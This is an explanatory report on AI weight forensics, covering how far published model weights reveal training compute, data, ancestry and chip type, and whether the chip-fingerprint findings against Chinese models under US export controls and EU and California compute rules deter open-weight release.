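# Whether forensic scrutiny discourages open-weight release of frontier AI models

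## What does a developer risk by publishing a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. They can also inspect the weights themselves, which sometimes hold traces of how the developer made them. Weight forensics is the work of inferring that history without the developer's cooperation. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, was its first large test and found signs that six Chinese models were made using restricted American chips. If published weights can supply evidence against the company that made them, companies and governments may decide that publishing is a mistake.

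### The options after training

A developer can publish a newly trained model's weights, offer the model only through an API, publish a smaller model distilled from it, or keep it for internal use. With API-only access, users send requests to a model on the developer's or a partner's servers and never receive the weights. Companies combine these options, and many sell API access to a model whose weights they also give away.

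A language model produces its answers by multiplying and adding numbers, and the weights are the multipliers. The developer gives them random starting values, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. Investigators care about the starting values because the type of chip that generated them can leave a recognizable numerical pattern, called a hardware fingerprint.

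Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Unemployment Labs use the usual estimate, which is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are the weights the model uses on any one token, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to correct the weight afterwards. A model with 50 billion active parameters that learns from 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but an outsider who wants to estimate the compute has to find the number of training tokens elsewhere, because the file does not list it.

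Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can distill its own large model into a cheaper one, or it can distill a competitor's model. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) recounts OpenAI's accusation in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained competing models on outputs from OpenAI's API.

Publishing the weights gives an investigator the most to work with, though training code and data usually stay private and developers tend not to disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on that company's platform in May 2026, found few disclosures of training hardware. Weight forensics can fill some of that gap. A developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so investigators can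 still examine the model years later with methods that nobody had thought of at release. Unemployment Labs examined models as old as DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024.

When a model is available only through an API, outsiders see little beyond its outputs. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) compares Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen model families in two ways, by examining their weights and architecture descriptions and by looking for patterns in how the models behave when queried. Behavior can point to distillation. For example, Kotasthane and colleagues mention that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, which any API user could notice. But ordinary queries do not reveal the random values from which training began.

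Publishing a student model exposes its weights, which may carry a fingerprint of the chips the developer used for it, but keeps the teacher private. If the developer only uses a model internally, the public can't run it. Whichever option the developer picks, employees can talk, chip sales leave records, and some regulators can demand access. The added detection risk is how much publishing raises the developer's chance of being caught, compared with keeping the weights private. It may be small for a developer whose suppliers are already under investigation.

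### The deterrence claim, step by step

The claim that forensic scrutiny discourages open-weight release is a chain of six steps.

1. **The weights carry evidence.** Something about the chips, the compute or the source of the training data has to survive training and any later editing of the file.
2. **Someone can read it.** That takes a working method, enough computing to apply it, and a person or agency with a reason to look.
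3. **The evidence shows a breach.** A fact about how a model was made is harmless until it contradicts a rule or a public statement. Unemployment Labs caution that their chip traces do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.
4. **The breach brings a cost.** Some authority, supplier or customer must be able and willing to impose one, and it must land on whoever decides about release.
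5. **The developer foresees this.** The decision-makers have to know about the risk before they publish.
6. **Withholding is the cheapest answer.** The developer could also obey the rule, declare the training run, try to scrub the traces, or publish anyway and accept the consequences.

The claim fails if any one of its steps is false. Even if the first step is false, however, a company that wrongly thinks investigators can read its weights might hold back for a while. That fear would probably fade as other companies published without trouble. The last step is also easy to underrate, because a developer that withholds its weights gives up everything it would have gained from release and avoids only the detection risk that release would have added.

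### Rules that the evidence could show were broken

Hardware fingerprints bear most directly on **US export controls** on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January 15, 2026, officials review exports to China case by case if a chip is below 21,000 TPP and has less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review if the exporter meets certain conditions. For other chips, officials start from a presumption of denial. Exporting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China requires a license, and Unemployment Labs note that no one has reported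 such a license.

The buyer's nationality matters as well as the destination. Since November 2023, advanced chips have required a license for any company headquartered in China, even if the company is putting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The agency addressed the rental of chips that belong to someone else in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each, or fewer if the chips are faster.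 The law firm calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

This makes the third step of the chain harder than it looks, because the same fingerprint would fit a smuggled chip, a chip sold without a license to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and a chip rented in Malaysia in the summer of 2026 on terms whose legality lawyers still dispute. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chip is responsible for obtaining any required license, so a developer's weights might be evidence mainly against its supplier. Publishing the weights is a separate act from acquiring the chips, and the November rule deleted the export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

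Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training such a model is legal, but *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks, though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Forensic evidence could reveal that a provider broke the law by failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission learns of an undeclared model, it may designate the model as having systemic risk.

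The 50-billion-parameter model above falls just short of the EU threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would put it over, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An investigator who knows the exact parameter count but is unsure of the token count by a third therefore cannot tell whether such a model exceeds the threshold. The same uncertainty would hardly matter for a model several times over it.

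Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The same cap applies to a provider that refuses the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The Act covers models offered in the EU through an API as well as those offered for download. A company that switches to an API-only service therefore keeps its weights from the public, but the Commission can still inspect its models.

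California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. An estimate based only on the model's size and its original training text leaves out this later training. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework if they pass the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Weights could help show whether a developer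 meets the compute condition, but not the revenue condition. As in Europe, a large training run does not break any rule by itself.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026).

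**No international ceiling on training compute is in force**, though some have been proposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses one as a worked example, in which states would agree on a threshold, left unspecified in the paper, and then check data centers for training runs above it. Such a run would itself be a violation, so evidence of compute alone could be enough to prove one. Under the EU and California rules, investigators must also show that the developer failed in a duty.

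### What a company stands to lose, and what a state does

The most visible cost for a company is a fine, and the size of the fine varies greatly between rules. California's civil penalties are up to $1 million, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50. A single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue for any developer large enough to be required to have a safety framework. The EU maximum is much higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million and face restrictions on selling its model in Europe.

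For a Chinese developer, access to chips is likely to matter more than any fine. The Commerce Department can add a foreign company to its Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to send that company American technology. The November rule also gives data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Since the rule depends on what a supplier knows, a public forensic report about a developer's model would make it harder for the supplier to claim it didn't know. The developer's customers might also leave, particularly those with American government contracts to protect, though that depends on how much they care about a model's origins when it is cheap and works well.

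This exposure varies by developer. An American company that bought its chips openly has almost nothing to fear from a hardware fingerprint, though it might worry about evidence of compute it had failed to declare. A Chinese company with restricted chips would worry more about the fingerprint than about undeclared compute. Any deterrent effect should therefore appear first among developers with something specific to hide, and a general retreat from open weights would need another explanation.

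A state's losses are harder to estimate. If evidence shows that a Chinese company used restricted chips, the Chinese government risks retaliation, even though it would not be in breach of a promise, since China is not a party to American export law. The retaliation can fall on companies that had no part in the offense, and such measures can spread widely. The November rule, for example, imposed new license requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

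Under a treaty, the state itself would have made the promise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because unilateral restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. One proven violation could then harm a government far more than the offending model benefits it, since its rivals might resume the training they had given up. A state therefore has a stronger reason than any company to keep incriminating weights unpublished. But secrecy is also riskier under a treaty, because treaty partners may infer a violation from a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming a violation in such cases.

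## How much can an investigator learn from weights alone?

An investigator who downloads a model can count its parameters exactly but can only estimate its training compute, and the estimate is often several times too high or too low. Comparing the file with other published models may show which one it descends from, and a few parts of the file contain hints about the training text. Hardware fingerprints provide evidence about the type of chip used, but not about how long it ran.

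### Size and architecture

A weights file is a collection of numerical tables, each with a fixed number of rows and columns. An investigator can find the parameter count by multiplying rows by columns for each table and adding the results. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) does this calculation layer by layer for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, most layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 of these layers, each with 257 experts of about 44 million weights, which makes 656 billion weights. The rest of the model adds about 15 billion, bringing the total to 671 billion.

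Training compute depends on the active parameters, which are far fewer than the total. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3, one expert handles every token, and the model picks eight of the other 256 for each token. Nine experts per layer plus the rest of the model come to roughly 37 billion parameters, which matches the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The configuration file released with the weights sets the number of experts picked at eight. A developer could misstate that number, but then the model would run badly for everyone who downloaded it.

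Even an exact count of weights depends on what one includes. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) reports 748.5 billion weights in a 2026 DeepSeek model, including 196.6 billion entries in a lookup table called Engram. An earlier count was 754.6 billion because it included values that belong to the storage format. These details hardly affect compute, since looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, and they matter far less than the uncertainty about the number of training tokens.

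### From parameters to compute

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). It has 37 billion active parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported its chip time, which allows a rough check of the formula. Training took 180,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours in all. If the formula is right, each chip averaged some 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of what an H800 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% of a chip's peak speed as typical for large training runs. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek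 used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, but the formula seems sound. However, the token count and the chip hours both came from DeepSeek, not from the weights.

A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the EU threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while 30 trillion would take 1.8 × 10^25, well above it.

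Real models vary even more than this. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists 8-billion-parameter models trained on anywhere from 1 trillion tokens to 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen3-8B), so their training compute differs by up to a factor of 36. Developers often train small models for much longer than would make the best use of training compute, because small models cost less to run.

Researchers who study open models have to get the training token count from other sources, which suggests that the weights don't hold a readable one. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares its model's compute with that of Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, but has to assume that Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens as for Qwen3. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training compute for models on a large scale, takes its training details from model cards, documentation and papers.

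Later stages of training add further unknowns. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reference copy of the model often processes them, and the developer then trains the model on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for each of the first two steps and the standard training compute for the third. A forward pass takes two operations per weight and training takes six, so each generated token requires 10 × N operations, where N is the number of weights, instead of the 6 × N for training alone. The finished weights don't record how many tokens the model generated, either.

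The EU's definition of training compute adds a legal complication because it includes work done outside the model. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic text for training, including any samples they discarded, but not the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of where their text came from. The Commission allows a 30% error margin in a provider's own estimate, even though the provider has its training logs to work from.

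### Estimating compute from test scores

Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, so an investigator can try to estimate a model's training compute from its scores. Epoch AI does this by collecting scores from models with known compute, fitting an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and finding the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. Anyone with API access can gather the same scores, so publishing the weights adds little to this kind of evidence.

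But large differences in compute can produce small differences in scores. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, tripling the tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model would raise its score by less than 6 points. The test has only 198 questions, so luck alone can easily shift a score by 3 points.

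Models also differ greatly in how much they get out of the same compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After controlling for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold. If the MMLU-Pro spread is roughly symmetrical, an investigator who inferred compute from a model's MMLU-Pro score would be wrong by a factor of more than six for about one model in five.

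Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but the method can still be too imprecise to settle a threshold case there. The compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, so it can account for most of the change in performance even if individual models are several times more or less efficient than the trend. A difference of that size can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on.

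Better methods, like more compute, make a model more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold per year. Their range ran from no improvement to 50-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. At the central rate, an investigator who thinks a developer's methods are six months older than they are will overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.4. A company with an unpublished improvement could therefore be suspected of using more compute than it did.

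Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis because distillation might disturb the relation between compute and capability. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 30.4% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on outputs from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, using about a thousandth as much compute as the original training. The fine-tuned model scores 49%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, someone who didn't know about the distillation would estimate that this model took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold. The true figure is less than a tenth of that threshold.

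The parameter count would reveal this mistake, because an 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on over 500 trillion tokens to use that much compute, which is implausible. But for a larger distilled model, the implied token count might look reasonable.

Epoch AI's error bands show roughly how accurately careful outsiders can estimate training compute. Its 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer has reported everything relevant, 10 when some details are ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges. For a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the widest band runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Even an estimate that uncertain could be enough to catch a developer that had exceeded a limit a hundredfold.

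### Signs of long training in the weights

An investigator can also look for marks that training leaves on the weights, which start out random and become more structured as the model learns. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, measures this structure without running the model or seeing its training data. For a layer with weight matrix W, it calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which is WᵀW up to scaling. These show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The tool then fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the number of eigenvalues near size λ is proportional to λ^−α. A lower α means a few patterns stand out more.

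According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), users of the tool read an α between 2 and 4 as a sign of a well-trained layer and a higher value as a sign of an under-trained, nearly random one. *SETOL* (2025), which develops a theory behind the tool, reports that α falls during training. If it fell at the same rate in every model, an investigator could use it to estimate how long a model had been trained.

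WeightWatcher, a tool that judges how well a model was trained from its weights alone, doesn't seem to be reliable for comparing models of different designs. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares models that use LayerNorm, the standard layer for keeping signals within a stable range, with models that use a substitute called DyT. After 1 million tokens of training, a 64-million-parameter model had an average α, the tool's measure of training quality, of 5.37 with LayerNorm and 3.14 with DyT. A WeightWatcher user would call the first under-trained and the second well trained. At the largest size tested, after 118 million tokens, the DyT model again looked better trained, with 92% of its layers in the tool's power-law range against 64% for LayerNorm, but its prediction error on new text was 28% higher.

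Larger models raise the same doubt. *SETOL* finds that every layer of Falcon-40b has an α between 2 and 6, while many layers of Llama-65b have an α above 6 and so look under-trained. But Meta trained Llama-65b on about 1.4 trillion tokens, against about 1 trillion for Falcon-40b, and by the formula Llama-65b used more than twice the compute.

Calibrating the measure on related models might help. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) tracks related spectral quantities through the training of two Pythia language models, whose developers published many intermediate checkpoints. One quantity rose steadily in the language models but stayed almost constant in image classifiers. An investigator would presumably want checkpoints from the suspect model's family, which a developer with something to hide is unlikely to supply. There appears to be no published method for estimating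 a large language model's token count from these measures with a known margin of error.

### Tokens the model never saw

The most promising way to estimate how long a model was trained may be to examine a part of it that training barely changes. A language model has an embedding table, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Training on text that contains a token changes that token's row. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, so the row of a token that never appears in the text only gets smaller.

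*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 analysis, examines the token embeddings of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. The embedding matrix has one row for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. About 936 rows have a length near 2, compared with more than 240 for the longest, and their tokens probably never occurred in training. According to the analysis, these rows could be used to estimate the number of training steps, assuming standard weight decay and a known learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

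If the learning rate is η and the decay setting is w, an untouched row shrinks by a factor of about (1 − ηw) per step. The number of steps is roughly ln(L₀/L) / (ηw), where L₀ is the row's starting length and L its final length. If the row has shrunk by a factor of 7.4, with an average learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, training took about 200,000 steps. At 50 million tokens per step, the model saw 10 trillion tokens. If the average learning rate was a third as high, the same row implies 30 trillion. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, whether it was over the EU threshold would depend on this one unknown setting.

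If a developer published its training settings, the estimate would be much better, but the developer could just as easily publish the token count itself. A developer could also overwrite the unused rows before release, and users would hardly notice.

The longest rows are more useful as evidence of what the training text contained. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes the data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Among the tokens with unusually long rows, the 2025 analysis found phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. It then tested whether several models could translate 50 of these tokens, on the reasoning that a model could only know the meaning of a token that appeared in its training data. The models recognized some of the phrases, and did better on those with more search hits on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation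 of 0.45). This is consistent with GitHub being a source, though phrases common on GitHub may be common elsewhere too.

GPT-5 was one of the models that recognized some of the phrases. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's weights, but its vocabulary is closely related to that of gpt-oss, so an outsider was able to get a list of suspicious tokens from the gpt-oss weights and try them on GPT-5. Publishing one model's weights can therefore expose something about another model whose weights the developer kept private.

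### Recovering the training data

An investigator can go beyond single phrases when two versions of a model are public. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, which gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. They then use the fine-tuned model to label a large pool of public text and calculate how training on each text would move the original model. Finally, they pick texts one at a time so that the combined movement points in the observed direction.

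In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters to sort news stories into four categories. Their method picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and a model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the true training data. The chosen passages were good substitutes for the original data, but they were barely closer to it than random passages were (1.07 against 1.11 on a measure of distance between datasets).

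The method did better when part of the true data was in the pool. So an investigator who suspected a company of training on a competitor's outputs might add such outputs to the pool and see whether the method picked them. This idea is speculative, since Morris and colleagues tested only ordinary public datasets. Their method also covers only fine-tuning. To apply it to the main training run, an investigator would need the random starting weights, which developers rarely publish.

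Related methods recover broader facts about a model's training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. Its average error is about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2-Small, two language models that are very small by current standards. The method in *The Reference Matters* (2026) can identify only coarse attributes of the training data, and only within a known family tree of models.

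*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) considers language models that examine another model's weights and name its training dataset. Even a correct answer can be weak evidence, because the examining model already has information about which public datasets are popular and may have produced the right name from that alone. An accused developer would surely raise this objection.

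### Showing that one model descends from another

Weight forensics is more reliable for establishing ancestry. Two models that start from different random values end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture and learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. An investigator can therefore compare two models of the same shape weight by weight. If billions of values nearly match, one model almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor.

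A developer can make a model's ancestry harder to trace by reordering the units inside a layer, which doesn't change what the model does, or by removing layers or blending several models together. Tools for comparing models at scale therefore combine several signals. Cisco uses five, all derived from the weights, to rank 184 models by similarity. The 22 Nvidia Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry had an average of about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbors, where chance would give just under two. The Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama had no Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbors.

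That is a clear statistical pattern, but it would be weak evidence against any single model. Cisco cautions that similarity can come from shared architecture, data or teachers, and it relied on release documents to identify the parent model. A near-exact match between two particular models would be much stronger evidence. Comparing weights is also unlikely to reveal distillation from a competitor's API, because a student model trained from its own random starting weights shares no weights with its teacher.

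Knowing a model's ancestry can also help an investigator estimate its training compute. When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission wants the total to include the compute used to produce those weights. So if an investigator can show that a model descends from one with known training compute, that amount is a minimum for the new model's total.

### What changes if the developer cooperates

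Proof-of-Training-Data is any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain training data produced a given set of weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a closely related scheme that governments could use. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and confirm that retraining from the transcript would have led to the saved weights. They could also calculate the training compute directly from the transcript.

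Shavit also wants inspectors to be able to confirm that no forbidden training run took place. Weight forensics can't do that, because it covers only the models that a developer chose to publish. Shavit's scheme would instead account for chips by tracking them from the factory onwards. It would miss runs on the hundreds of thousands of older chips that lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to find.

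Published weights could still help such inspectors, because an honest transcript has to lead to the weights everyone else has downloaded. Without a transcript, someone building a case against a developer would have to work with the following.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count and architecture | The exact size, and the number of active parameters | Any breach of a compute rule, unless the token count is known |
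| 6 × N × D with a reported token count | Approximate compute for the main training run | Compute for unreported stages, or whether the reported count is true |
| Test scores | That compute was probably far above or below a threshold | Which side of the threshold a borderline model is on, especially if it is distilled |
| Spectral measures | That layers look more or less structured | A token count with a known error |
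| Rows of unused tokens | The number of training steps, if the settings are known | Anything reliable if the settings are secret or the developer has edited the rows |
| Rows of rare tokens | That the model probably saw certain phrases | Which documents they came from, or whether using them was illegal |
| Recovery of fine-tuning data | Text that resembles the data, given the base model | That the developer used a particular document |
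| Weight-by-weight comparison | That two models share an ancestor | Which is the parent, or whether the developer had permission |

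## What happened when researchers found chip traces in Chinese open models?

Months before anyone published technical evidence, American officials accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia chips. Both companies still released their models' weights. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs reported traces of such chips in those weights and in models from two other Chinese companies. The US government tightened its chip rules within days, though probably for other reasons. It is too early to tell whether the discovery will make developers more reluctant to release weights.

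### Accusations before the evidence

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

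On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal the chips, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the allegation.

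DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April. Anyone could then download the evidence that DePue later used, but it took about seven months for someone to find it.

In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Ferreira reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) that the Commerce Department was investigating, although renting such chips abroad was apparently lawful. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model about a week after the accusation.

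Neither official released anything that an outsider could check. Governments are often unwilling to reveal how they learned something, which makes their accusations easy to deny. But they can cite evidence from published weights without exposing a source.

### How starting values identify a chip

A new model's random starting values come from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns one input, the seed, into a long series of numbers. The same seed and settings always produce the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment. DePue studied Philox, the generator that the software library PyTorch uses on graphics chips.

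Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a graphics chip fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the job among many threads that run in parallel, and that the number of threads depends on the chip. For a large job, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores, so they use 270,336 threads. Among Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 and use 311,296.

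The number of threads determines where each random number goes. In simplified form, the first thread fills the first position, then skips ahead by the total number of threads and fills another. On a Hopper chip, the first thread's second number goes in position 270,337. A B200 has more threads, so that position gets the first number from thread 270,337. The same seed therefore produces a different order on each chip, and someone who can reconstruct the order can work out the number of cores.

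Training then changes most of the weights, leaving only what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. But the embedding rows of unused tokens only shrink, and because every number in a row shrinks by about the same factor, the pattern survives.

A weak correlation can still be convincing if there are enough weights. Suppose an investigator compares n weights with the starting values that a guessed seed and core count would have produced, and finds a correlation of r. If the guess is wrong, r should be close to zero, with a standard deviation (sigma) of about 1/√n. The strength of the match is therefore about r√n sigma. A correlation of 0.01 can't be detected from any single weight, but over 100 million weights it is a 100-sigma match.

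DePue did not know the seeds, so the investigation was a search. It ran in three steps:

1. Try many seeds and core counts, and calculate the starting values that each combination would produce.
2. Pick the combination that best fits the surviving traces.
3. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on other weights that played no part in the search.

The third step matters because a search through enough combinations will always find one that fits by chance. A chance fit should disappear when the investigator tests it on fresh weights.

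Another experiment from the same month supports the general principle. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra recovered a random seed from weights that training had changed only through weight decay. Astra reversed the decay through all 392 training steps to recover the original values. In one case, 833 of these values were enough to determine the generator's entire internal state, which had 19,968 unknowns, and from that the seed. The experiment used a generator that Astra could solve with linear equations, and it did not test whether weights reveal the type of chip. But it shows that someone without the developer's records can recover a seed exactly from trained weights.

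### What DePue found

Six models matched Blackwell. The table gives DePue's identification for each and a rough estimate of how many chips the training run needed.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
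| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model trained further, so the six models probably represent five training runs. DeepSeek's two models match different types of Blackwell chip, which suggests the company had access to at least two separate systems.

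Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper, and the switch to Blackwell came at different times. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, released in August, still matches Hopper, while Ling-3.1-flash, released two months later, matches Blackwell. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches Blackwell's B200 or B300. A fault in the method would be unlikely to produce such an orderly sequence.

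The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper rather than Blackwell. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model. A Hopper match doesn't clear a developer of using restricted chips, however, because the H100, H200 and H800 share a fingerprint. Nvidia designed the H800 for sale in China after the United States restricted the H100.

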